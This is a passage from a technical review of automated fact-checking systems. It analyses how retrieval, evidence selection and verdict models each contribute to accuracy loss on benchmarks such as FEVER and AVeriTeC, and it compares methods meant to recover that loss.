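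A model can be more accurate with retrieved evidence than with gold evidence. *Peerify* (2026) tested models on checking claims against passages from scientific papers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98.8% with the gold paragraph to 90.4% with retrieved passages, but that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.6% to 86.0%. The search supplied ten passages, including text next to the gold paragraph, which apparently gave the smaller model useful context. If the extra text helps, the difference in accuracy between gold and retrieved evidence can understate the harm from bad retrieval.

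Retrieved evidence can be worse than none. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a classifier for biomedical claims had a macro F1 of 69.2% with gold evidence, 54.7% with the claim alone and 38.6% with retrieved research abstracts. A language model in the same study scored 64.8%, 33.1% and 34.3%, respectively. Replacing gold evidence with retrieved abstracts lowered both scores by about 30 points. Compared with using the claim alone, retrieval lowered the classifier's score by about 16 points and barely changed the language model's.

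Strong current models can show the same effect. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the models in the main comparison. On a set of 63 AVeriTeC claims, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.3% with gold evidence, 81.0% with the claim alone, and 38.1% with retrieved evidence. Compared with having no evidence, it judged about four more claims correctly with gold evidence and 27 fewer with retrieved evidence. The claim-only score is needed to see that most of the 49-point drop from gold to retrieved evidence came from retrieved evidence making the model less accurate, rather than from a failure to find evidence.

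Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems. When Pavlíček and colleagues checked the same claims with the same model, first against small stores of annotated evidence and then against the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

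## Which step loses the accuracy: search, selection or judgement

A system can miss the evidence in its search, drop it when selecting sentences, or keep it and still give the wrong verdict. Overall accuracy doesn't show which step failed, so researchers have to examine individual errors. Thorne and colleagues did this by hand for FEVER's baseline in 2018, and Pavlíček and colleagues did it for a newer system in 2026 by tracking the gold evidence through every step.

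### FEVER's 961 errors

Thorne and colleagues examined 961 test claims that had received no credit under the FEVER score because of a wrong label, missing evidence or both.

| Finding | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no correct evidence | 560 | 58% |
| The system returned valid evidence that the annotators had missed | 210 | 22% |
| The system found suitable evidence but gave the wrong verdict | 133 | 14% |
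| The claim did not meet the guidelines | 41 | 4% |
| The annotators had given the wrong label | 13 | 1% |
| The system's new evidence contradicted the gold evidence | 5 | 1% |

The counts add up to one more than the sample, so the categories hardly overlap. The five contradictions came from mistaken identities or from inconsistencies in Wikipedia, where one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another 42nd.

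Search failed about four times as often as judgement in this sample, but the FEVER score exaggerates the difference. Of the 961 claims, 274 had the right label and counted as errors only because they lacked the required evidence. The other 687 had the wrong label. Search failed for 286 of these (42%) if all 274 correctly labelled claims were among the 560 search failures, and for 560 (82%) if none were. Some of the 560 may be NotEnoughInfo (NEI) claims, for which there was no correct evidence to find.

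A failed search also makes it impossible to tell whether the verdict model would have misjudged the claim with the right evidence. The baseline's verdict model was wrong on 19% of development claims even with gold evidence, so a perfect search would not have corrected all 560 errors.

### Valid evidence that the annotators missed

The 210 claims with new evidence reflect a fault in the benchmark. FEVER's annotators missed more than a quarter of the sentences that experts found, often for claims with plenty of evidence. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor," an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films. A system that returns one of those sentences and answers "supported" is right, but it gets no point unless it also returns a sentence the annotators marked.

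The baseline's FEVER score on the test set was 31.87%, so 68.13% of claims earned no point. If 21.85% of those claims, or about 15% of the test set, had valid but unmarked evidence, counting it could have raised the score to at most 47%. The real gain would have been smaller, since the system probably gave some of these claims the wrong label.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem for NEI claims because it can make the assigned label wrong. Thorne and colleagues report that, of the 618 claims volunteers rechecked after the 2018 contest, 87 labelled NEI should have been labelled supported (44) or refuted (43). A system gets no point for such a claim if it finds the overlooked evidence and judges it correctly, but gets one if it finds nothing and answers NEI. The volunteers mostly checked claims that many systems had got wrong, so the proportion of mislabelled NEI claims in the whole test set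 is probably lower.

The organisers added the new evidence to the test set. This helps later systems that return the same sentences as the 2018 entrants, but not those that return different sentences. Aly and colleagues left precision out of the FEVEROUS score for a similar reason, since it would penalise systems for returning correct evidence that nobody had marked.

Newer benchmarks have label errors too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including HoVer. They inspected 344 examples where a model disagreed with the label and gave reasoning that passed three automated checks. The model was wrong in 68 of these, the label was wrong in 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous. Correcting for these problems changed the ranking of verdict models, and MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second to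 fifth of nine.

### The same claims with small and full evidence stores

Pavlíček and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 to check each of 293 claims twice. The claims came from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, the benchmark of real-world claims.

The first evidence stores were so small that almost any search would find the gold evidence. FEVER's had 46 passages, FEVER 2.0's had 52, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten questions and answers written by annotators. The second stores were the full collections, with 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 and 55 million passages from archived web pages for AVeriTeC. With both sets of stores, the system ran the hybrid search described earlier once per claim.

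| Dataset | Claims | Accuracy, small store | Accuracy, full store | Loss (points) | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 100 | 81.0% | 62.0% | 19.0 | 9.8 to 30.3 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 93 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 17.2 | 4.4 to 29.7 |
| AVeriTeC | 100 | 65.0% | 36.0% | 29.0 | 17.0 to 41.0 |

The intervals are wide because each dataset contributes only about 100 claims. The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, which may have affected its accuracy. They later ran the full Wikipedia search on 714 claims they had not used before, and accuracy was similar, at 63.4% on FEVER and 52.4% on FEVER 2.0. They did not test those claims with small stores, so the estimate of the loss comes only from the original 293.

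### Related pages and NEI claims

On Wikipedia, nearly all of the loss falls on NEI claims:

| Claims | Number | Correct, small store | Correct, full store |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 66 | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, NEI | 34 | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted | 62 | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, NEI | 31 | 25 | 8 |

NEI claims have no gold evidence, so they added nothing to the small stores. For 39 of the 65 NEI claims, the small store contained no text on the subject, and the system got all but one right. The other 26 were variants of claims with gold evidence, so the store contained related sentences, and the system got 15 wrong. The full Wikipedia store has pages on the subjects of all 65 claims, and with that store the system got 51 wrong. It answered "supported" or "refuted" for 48 of these and failed to produce a usable result for the other three.

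Most of the FEVER loss therefore comes from NEI claims becoming harder. The small store makes them easy in the same way that random sentences do in FEVER's gold test. The system also did poorly on NEI claims among the 714 further claims, getting 67 of 238 right.

Some of the 48 supported and refuted verdicts may be correct. FEVER's annotators missed evidence for some NEI claims, and a search of all of Wikipedia could have found it. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified these verdicts, so their results show that the system disagreed with the labels more often, but not whether the system or the labels were correct.

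Accuracy on supported and refuted claims hardly changed even though the search delivered complete gold evidence less often. Complete evidence reached the verdict model for 65 FEVER claims with the small store and 54 with the full one. With keyword search alone, it did so for only 43, yet overall accuracy on FEVER was 66%, against 62% for hybrid search. The model must have judged some claims correctly from partial evidence, unmarked evidence or memory. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) found something similar in question answering: all three models it compared correctly answered at least 35% of questions from one dataset when the retrieved text was insufficient.

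Related but insufficient evidence also misleads other verdict models. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) tested models on 54 scientific examples whose evidence people had confirmed to be related but insufficient. A model trained on unrelated passages as its NEI examples labelled 22% of the 54 as NEI and 57% as supported. Qwen2.5-7B, prompted without fine-tuning, labelled 96% as NEI, partly because it gave that label too often overall.

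The way a system combines evidence can also cause it to label "not enough information" (NEI) claims as supported or refuted. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, one verdict model scored each sentence separately, and the program then compared only the support and contradiction scores. This method labelled 978 of 1,025 NEI claims as supported or refuted. For one of them, the model gave "neutral" a probability of 97%, but the program still answered "supported". All three language models in the study correctly answered NEI for that claim.

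### Wrong verdicts with the evidence in hand

With the small stores, Pavlíček and colleagues' search found complete gold evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong. In 56 of these errors, the verdict model had received all the gold evidence.

One of the 56 was the FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The error arose after the search had succeeded:

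1. The search returned the gold sentence, which describes the holiday as honouring exactly those contributions.
2. The verdict model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, and the model marked the sentence as refuting it.
3. In the field for the final verdict, the model wrote "supported".
4. A program then checked the answer, found no passage marked as supporting the claim and changed the verdict to NEI.

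The program in the last step applies four validation rules meant to stop the system from giving verdicts it cannot justify. When a verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with NEI. The table shows how the rules affected the verdicts on the 293 claims with the small stores.

| Rule | Requirement | Verdicts changed | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | A supported or refuted verdict needs a passage that the model marked the same way with a confidence of at least 0.6. | 9 | 3 | 1 |
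| Attribution | If the claim contains a reporting phrase such as "said" or "according to", a second call to the model must confirm who said what and when. | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Conflict | The verdict must be "conflicting evidence" if the model marked passages on both sides, and only then. | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Coverage | For a supported verdict, the model must report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

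The remaining nine changes replaced one wrong verdict with another. Overall, the rules lowered the number of correct verdicts from 220 to 215. They made little difference on the Wikipedia datasets but lowered AVeriTeC accuracy from 71% to 65%. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 66% on those AVeriTeC claims.

The attribution rule caused most of the damage because it looks for reporting verbs without checking how the claim uses them. It applied to a claim about Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case because the claim contained "declared", and to "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program mistook "states" for a verb. The fault would be easy to fix, but accuracy alone would not have revealed it, because the verdicts looked like cases where the model had found the evidence insufficient.

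With the full stores, the validation rules removed 14 correct AVeriTeC verdicts and corrected one wrong one. Without these rules, accuracy would have fallen from 71% to 49%, a loss of 22 points instead of 29. Validation therefore caused about a quarter of the measured loss on AVeriTeC.

### Answering NEI despite sufficient evidence

The most common error with the small stores was an NEI verdict on a claim that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the verdict model had the complete gold evidence. The validation rules changed the verdict to NEI in 18 of the 33, and the model itself returned NEI in the other 15.

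Pavlíček and colleagues used Claude to sort the 15 cases by cause, and nobody independently checked the categories. In most of the Wikipedia cases, the model required a more explicit statement than the annotators had needed. For example, one claim said that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, and the model did not treat a description of it as a science-fiction film as a refutation. That seems reasonable, since a film can be both. FEVER's guidelines treat occupations and citizenships the same way.

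Four of the eight AVeriTeC cases were claims that started on satirical or fake news sites. The annotators treated that origin as refuting the claim, while the model's verdict was that the passages did not address the event itself. The other four needed an evaluation or a calculation, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage. Clearer instructions about which inferences to accept might correct some of these verdicts, but another search would not help because the model already had the evidence.

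*Peerify* found a similar pattern when verdict models checked claims against scientific papers. It examined 150 errors from five models on claims with known labels. The search had missed the supporting passage in 54 cases (36%), and 13 answers were in an unusable format. In the other 83 (55%), the verdict model applied too strict a standard.

### Ten verdict models with identical evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether these errors were specific to one model by giving ten models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the same passages for all 293 claims. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, from 60% to 80% on FEVER 2.0 and from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, and no model was best on all three.

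All ten models sometimes ended with NEI on claims that were supported or refuted. Of 215 such claims, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with NEI on 17, the fewest, and a Nemotron model on 82, the most. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did so on 37 and the 122-billion-parameter one on 28. Of the 476 NEI verdicts across the ten models, 391 were the models' own answers and 85 came from validation rules. At least seven models ended with NEI on the same 26 claims, so some claims or passages were probably difficult for any model.

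Models other than the small one also made errors like the Labor Day one. In 27 cases, from eight of the ten models, the final verdict contradicted every passage that the model had marked with confidence. Taking the verdict from those marks would have given the correct label in 19 of the 27. The validation rules helped some models and hurt others, with effects ranging from four more correct verdicts to 15 fewer.

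The researchers did not trace the gold evidence in these passages, so some of the NEI verdicts may have been justified. In a companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), they addressed this by giving every model the annotators' evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages written for other claims. The 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while the 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly. The larger model answered NEI much more often and was no more accurate when it chose another verdict.

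The companion study also withheld the annotated evidence, leaving just the unrelated passages. The systems gave a verdict other than NEI on only 7% to 14% of claims, so they were fairly good at detecting that evidence was missing. The main study's system was also fairly good at this when a small store had nothing on the claim's subject.

### Searching more than once

If one search misses something, a system can use the results to search again. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France." Checking it takes one passage that names Mira as the founder, a second that gives Mira's birthplace as Alder and a third that places Alder in France. A search for the original claim may well miss the third passage, which mentions neither Acme nor its founder.

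They tested three procedures with the full stores:

- The *gate* asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, what is missing. It can search up to three times.
- The *question ledger* has the model write up to three questions first. It searches for each one and then follows up on those still unanswered.
- The *tool agent* lets the model choose its own searches, read passages and decide when to stop, with a limit of six searches.

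| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | about 1 |
| Single search, run again | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% | about 1 |
| Gate | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question ledger | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | about 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

None of these methods recovered the accuracy lost in moving to the full stores. Most of the differences are no larger than the difference between two runs of the single search. In the second run, the verdict model received the same input as in the first for 292 of the 293 claims but gave a different verdict on 32. The cause may be how the server stores and reuses earlier computations, but the researchers did not confirm this. When they reran everything with less of this variation, the gate gained one to four points over a single search, but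 the ledger and agent still had no clear advantage.

The tool agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC is the most promising result, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. On the 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and a single search scored 55.7%. The 95% interval for the difference rules out a gain of more than about two points.

The extra searches found little more gold evidence. The gate and the ledger completed the evidence for at most three more claims per dataset. The tool agent passed along complete evidence for 43 FEVER claims, compared with 54 for a single search, because it found no more than the single search did and then dropped some of what it found. Better retrieval would also have improved accuracy little on the Wikipedia claims, because most of the loss there came from NEI claims that had no gold evidence to find.

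A fourth procedure, which plans a chain of dependent questions such as "Who founded Acme?" and "Where was Mira born?", ran only with the small stores. Its accuracy was 14 to 23 points below that of a single search. The model often failed to produce the structured answers it needed, and each failure counted as an error. Every search procedure in the study used the same 9-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might do better.

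### Missing pages on AVeriTeC

Accuracy fell most on AVeriTeC, but its two stores differ in content as well as size. The small stores contain answers that annotators wrote while working out the verdict, and some of these answers state the fact-checker's conclusion. The full stores contain the text of web pages, so the model has to draw that conclusion itself. The 29-point loss includes the effects of both this difference and the harder search, which the study cannot separate.

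The loss was larger for refuted claims than for supported ones. Correct verdicts fell from 42 to 20 on the 66 refuted claims and from 17 to 14 on the 21 supported claims. Some of the evidence was impossible to find because it was missing from the archived collection. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cite web pages, only 39 had every cited page in the collection, and the search returned text from all the cited pages for only six.

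Missing pages do not explain the whole drop. Accuracy fell from 67% to 33% on the 39 claims with every cited page in the collection, and from 63% to 38% on the 60 claims with at least one page missing. The next table combines all three datasets and shows where the gold evidence was first lost for each error on a claim that had gold evidence.

| First problem | Errors, small stores | Errors, full stores |
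|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the store but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence found but not selected | 2 | 3 |
| No usable result | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| **Total** | **62** | **90** |

An error counts as a wrong verdict with complete evidence only if nothing went wrong earlier, and few AVeriTeC claims got that far in the full stores. "Complete" also has a weaker meaning in the full stores, where a passage from each cited page is enough even if it is the wrong passage. The drop from 56 to 20 in this last category therefore does not mean that the model judged evidence better. Selection caused few errors in either condition.

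*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck, because gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. That gain alone doesn't separate the effect of supplying missing evidence from the effect of removing misleading text. Misleading text did reduce accuracy in that study, where Llama models did worse on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, when passages found by BM25 were added.

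In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) manually analysed 250 errors from their system, which checks claims against Wikipedia. Search failures were also the largest category there. The most common failure was finding a page about the wrong person or thing, often one with a similar name. Most of the errors labelled supported or refuted claims "uncertain", the opposite of what Pavlíček and colleagues found on Wikipedia, probably partly because R2VC replaces low-confidence verdicts with "uncertain". This rule is least likely to catch search failures, because the system's confidence was highest on those errors. The system estimates confidence partly from how well the claim matches the retrieved text, and the match can be close even when the page is about someone else.

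## Methods meant to recover the lost accuracy

Researchers have tried to repair every step of the pipeline by retraining the program that selects sentences, cleaning up the retrieved text, letting the model search again and changing how it reaches a verdict. Most of the gains over a comparable system are only a few points. Their source is also hard to tell, because most teams report final accuracy without checking whether the system found more of the evidence. FER, from 2023, is the only method below with published figures for how much gold evidence it returns.

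### Training the selector on the verdict model's output

A sentence can be relevant to a claim without helping the verdict model judge it. In *From Relevance to Utility*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the sentence selector in their system, FER, with feedback from the verdict model. FER works on FEVER claims.

1. An entity search finds Wikipedia pages, and a BERT ranker keeps 25 candidate sentences.
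2. A second BERT network reads the claim and all the candidates together and estimates how likely each one is to be gold evidence.
3. During training, a fixed verdict model judges the claim once with the gold evidence $E^*$ and once with the selected sentences $\hat{E}$.
4. The program adds two losses. One penalises wrong guesses about which sentences are gold evidence, and the other is

$$L_{\text{utility}} = P(y \mid c, E^*) - P(y \mid c, \hat{E}),$$

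where $y$ is the correct label. If the verdict model gives that label a probability of 0.9 with gold evidence and 0.6 with the selected sentences, this loss is 0.3. Training lowers it by favouring sentences that lead the verdict model to the right answer.

The table compares the evidence that FER, KGAT and GERE return on the FEVER test set. GERE is an earlier system that, like FER, is meant to return only a few sentences. Precision is the share of returned sentences that annotators marked as evidence.

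| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | 25.21% | 87.47% | 39.14% |
| GERE | 54.30% | 77.16% | 63.74% |
| FER without the feedback loss | 71.84% | 80.87% | 76.08% |
| FER | 79.35% | 78.34% | 78.84% |

FER returns far fewer irrelevant sentences than KGAT but misses more of the evidence. The feedback added 2.8 points of F1, less than half of FER's lead over GERE.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the evidence used by five existing verdict models with FER's sentences. Label accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points and the FEVER score by 0.2 to 2.9. KGAT gained the least, with its FEVER score rising from 69.40% to 69.61%. By the formula given earlier, FER's lower recall reduces KGAT's highest possible score from about 92% to 86%, so removing distracting sentences seems to have made up for the lost evidence. After training, FER no longer needs the feedback, so it adds only one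 BERT pass per claim.

### Rewriting the evidence and rechecking doubtful verdicts

A large language model can filter evidence without special training. In *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, Sun, Wang and Xu (2026) search Wikipedia with BM25 for up to three names from the claim. A language model discards irrelevant results and rewrites the rest as one short paragraph. The same model then gives a verdict, its reasoning and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.90 on HoVer or 0.85 on FEVEROUS, another call reviews the reasoning and may change the verdict.

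The next table shows macro F1 on HoVer, split by how many articles are needed to verify a claim, and on a simplified version of FEVEROUS. Both tests use two labels and count claims with insufficient evidence as refuted.

| Version | HoVer, 2 articles | HoVer, 3 articles | HoVer, 4 articles | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing system | 71.82% | 62.03% | 59.23% | 68.61% |
| Full method | 69.33% | 63.98% | 60.95% | 72.55% |
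| Without rewriting | 66.15% | 60.29% | 57.50% | 70.41% |
| Without rechecking | 65.19% | 61.69% | 60.53% | 69.57% |
| Searching with the whole claim | 69.15% | 63.37% | 60.34% | 63.46% |

Rewriting added 2 to 4 points. Rechecking added about 4 points on the simplest HoVer claims but less than half a point on the hardest. Searching with names instead of the whole claim had the largest single effect, adding 9 points on FEVEROUS.

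Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the text against the gold evidence before and after rewriting, but did not measure recall. On FEVEROUS, the completeness rating rose from 2.58 to 3.19. Deleting and paraphrasing text cannot add missing facts, so the rewriting model may have filled gaps from memory. In the paper's main example, the passages shown for the film *East/West* describe districts of Leeds and Vancouver, yet the rewritten paragraph names Oleg Menshikov as the film's star. The name could have come from another retrieved document, but if it came from memory, a correct verdict would be little evidence of how well the search worked.

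The method needs two language model calls per claim and a third for each doubtful verdict. The paper gives no figures for how often the third call happens or what it costs.

### One claim with one search and with two

The *East/West* claim is a good test of repeated search. According to the claim, the actor who starred in the film was also a director and appeared in a comedy with Anatoly Ravikovich. The actor is Menshikov and the comedy is *The Pokrovsky Gate*, but the claim contains neither name. A search for the claim's words may therefore find the pages on *East/West* and Ravikovich but miss the page on Menshikov. With only those two pages, the model has no evidence that Menshikov directed anything, and the right verdict is NEI.

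A second search can fix this, as in the following illustration.

| Search | Query | What the results establish | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | the claim itself | Menshikov starred in *East/West*. Ravikovich was in *The Pokrovsky Gate*. | whether Menshikov was a director and was in the same comedy |
| Second | Oleg Menshikov | Menshikov was a director and appeared in *The Pokrovsky Gate*. | nothing |

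The second search works because the first one supplied a name to search for. If the first had returned only districts of Leeds and Vancouver, searching again with similar words would probably fail. The system would need another approach, such as finding Ravikovich's comedy and looking up its cast. More searching also cannot help when the evidence store lacks the page or the model misreads the evidence it has.

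Even successful searches may change few verdicts. Suppose the first search misses evidence for 30 of 100 claims, the model detects the gap for 20 of them, and a second search finds the missing evidence for 10. If accuracy on those 10 rises from 55% to 90%, the system gains three or four correct verdicts, minus any that the additional text makes wrong.

### Searching until the model is confident

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the model decide whether to search. At each turn, the model reads the claim and the evidence so far, then either labels the claim "true" or "false" or writes a Google query. It starts with no evidence, so it can answer from memory without searching. The system also stops when it reaches a fixed limit or when consecutive queries or results are nearly identical, since models tend to repeat themselves.

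FIRE was tested on 559 claims from three datasets built from chatbot answers. The table compares it with SAFE, which makes a fixed number of searches for every claim. Both used GPT-4o. The scores are F1 on false claims, and the cost covers all 559 claims.

| System | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | $9.27 | 4.62 |
| FIRE | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | $3.95 | 1.31 |
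| FIRE without search | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | $1.70 | 1.03 |

FIRE roughly matched SAFE at less than half the cost. Its searches helped on FacTool-QA, but on the other two datasets GPT-4o did slightly better without searching. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, requiring at least one search nearly doubled the search cost without improving F1, and requiring two lowered F1.

Xie and colleagues measured accuracy and cost but not how often the searches found the needed evidence. They did examine 135 errors by hand, attributing 30 to insufficient or inaccurate evidence and another 44 to faults in the datasets, such as unclear claims, text that was not a claim, and wrong labels.

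*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports a similar procedure with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After reading the first results, the model could give a verdict or ask for a second search that returned eight passages instead of three.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Optional second search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
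| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the second search recovered 6 of the 31 correct verdicts lost when retrieved evidence replaced gold evidence. Accuracy was still far below the 81.0% the model scored with no evidence. On ClimateCheck, the second search reduced the number of correct verdicts by two.

The model triggered a second search for only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims but gave 33 wrong verdicts, so at least 17 of the wrong verdicts came without a second search. A rule that stops searching when the model is confident cannot catch these errors, and R2VC's confidence rule has the same weakness.

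### Agents that search the web

*Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. The main model has no internet access but can write search queries. A second model, which sees the query but not the claim, searches the web and returns a summary. The main model can request up to ten searches before it answers "true" or "false".

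One statement in their tests accused oil companies of price gouging, based on prices in June 2008 and March 2022. GPT-4 searched for the price in each month and then decided that high prices alone did not prove gouging. Unlike in the Menshikov example, neither query depended on the other's result, so a system could have run both at once.

The table gives macro F1 for a version of GPT-4 released in January 2024. LIAR-New is a collection of statements checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

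| Dataset | Without search | With search | Searches per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New | 58.9% | 71.7% | about 1.1–1.2 |
| FEVER | 93.3% | 93.7% | about 0.4–0.6 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 84.6% | 84.7% | about 0.9 |

Search made almost no difference on the two FEVER datasets. Tian and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned most of the facts, since Wikipedia was very likely in its training data. For GPT-3.5, however, search lowered macro F1 on FEVER 2.0 from 75.9% to 71.0%.

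The 13-point gain on LIAR-New came almost entirely from true statements. GPT-4's F1 on the 93 true statements in the sample rose from 24% to 52%, whereas its F1 on the 495 false ones rose only from 91.6% to 92.8%. Search therefore mainly kept the model from labelling true statements as false.

PolitiFact was also the source the agent consulted most often, and its articles can reveal the answer. With a different search tool, blocking PolitiFact lowered GPT-4's macro F1 from 70.3% to 66.9%, still well above its score without search. But other fact-checking sites remained available, so the result does not show how well the agent would do on a claim that nobody had checked.

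The researchers evaluated final verdicts and source quality, but not whether the agent found a particular set of evidence. Each search adds a call to the second model and another turn for the main one. On LIAR-New, this means roughly two additional calls per statement.

### Weighing conflicting evidence

Searching more widely can bring back sources that contradict one another. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, score each piece of evidence separately before combining them. A language model labels each one as supporting, refuting or irrelevant and rates its directness, its match with the claim's details, its reliability and its informativeness from 0 to 1. The average of the four ratings is the quality score $q_i$. The program then adds up the scores on each side:

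$$A_{\text{support}} = \sum_{i \in \text{supporting}} q_i, \qquad A_{\text{refute}} = \sum_{i \in \text{refuting}} q_i$$

If two posts repeating a rumour score 0.3 each and a scientific journal's statement refuting it scores 0.9, the refuting side wins by 0.9 to 0.6. Four such posts would outweigh the journal by 1.2 to 0.9, so repetition can still affect this step. The program then discards low-quality evidence, and the language model checks whether the remaining text on the winning side justifies a verdict. A supported verdict must pass a further check. Any claim that fails becomes refuted, because CoVer has no NEI label.

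The main test uses 33,686 posts from X on which users had written conflicting Community Notes, the platform's system for adding context to posts. CoVer's accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 82.8% for Confact, a method that takes each source's reputation into account. Always answering "refuted" would score 81.5%. Confact had the higher macro F1, 73.4% compared with 68.0% for CoVer, because it correctly labelled 66% of the supported posts and CoVer only 31%.

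CoVer also used more computation, averaging 5.34 GPT-4o calls per claim at about $0.006, whereas a single Confact call cost $0.0035. With the same number of calls, Confact's accuracy was 85.5%, almost equal to CoVer's. CoVer had a clearer advantage in identifying which notes users had rated helpful, with 88.5% accuracy against 78.0% for the best competitor with as many calls.

Nearly all of these tests supplied the evidence, so they measure how well a method judges claims rather than how well it finds evidence. In a small test with retrieved evidence, CoVer had a macro F1 of 69.6%, compared with 59.2% for the strongest baseline. Zhang and colleagues reported only the verdicts from that test, not how much of the needed evidence the search found.

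### Larger models, repeated votes and divided roles

The companion study by Pavlíček and colleagues, which supplied the annotators' evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, also compares several methods that use more computation to reach a verdict. None of the methods could search.

One method, the Tribunal, assigns different roles to separate model calls. Two calls propose findings for or against the claim and quote passages as proof. A program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes without knowing what it was meant to prove. A final program turns the accepted findings into a verdict. If there are none, it abstains, which counts as NEI.

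| Method | Correct of 300 | Calls per claim | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter model, one reading | 186 | 1.1 | 3,754 | 46 |
| 27-billion-parameter model, one reading | 156 | 1.1 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Small model, majority of five readings | 196 | 5.5 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Small model, Tribunal alone | 164 | 3.7 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Small model, one reading unless the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 | 4.8 | about 21,000 | 157 |

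Taking the majority of five readings raised accuracy by about three points, as did combining one reading with the Tribunal. Each method used roughly five times as many tokens. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.3 to 6.7 points for the majority vote and 0 to 6 points for the combination. The combination corrected 16 verdicts but made 7 correct ones wrong.

The Tribunal did badly alone because it abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the small model had judged correctly in one reading. One was the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. All three single models reported for this claim labelled it "refuted", but six versions of the Tribunal abstained. In the version the researchers describe in detail, the auditor also found that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim did not name a time period.

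Using the larger model for some roles made little difference to accuracy. The outcome depended mostly on the auditor. Versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models had proposed the findings. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the single model's.

The 27-billion-parameter model lost points by being stricter than the annotators. One claim named two men who had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men, so the larger model answered "not enough information" (NEI), while the annotators and the smaller model answered "supported". The researchers had developed the prompt with the smaller model and turned off step-by-step reasoning, so a different setup might favour the larger model.

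This study used fixed evidence, so it could not measure evidence recovery. In an earlier run, Pavlíček and colleagues used retrieved web pages for 100 AVeriTeC claims. The small model judged 50 of them correctly after one reading. Adding a further search and a second verdict raised the tokens per claim from 4,610 to 9,533 but did not change whether any verdict was correct.

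## What changes when the evidence comes from somewhere other than Wikipedia

A search system can only find evidence that its evidence store contains. Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2022), in *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, give the example of a claim that water vapour is the main greenhouse gas. With Wikipedia as the store, their system found sentences about water vapour amplifying warming, but none that ranked it first among greenhouse gases, and predicted "not enough information" (NEI). With a store of scientific abstracts, the same system found a sentence describing water vapour as the most abundant and powerful greenhouse gas, and correctly predicted "supported".

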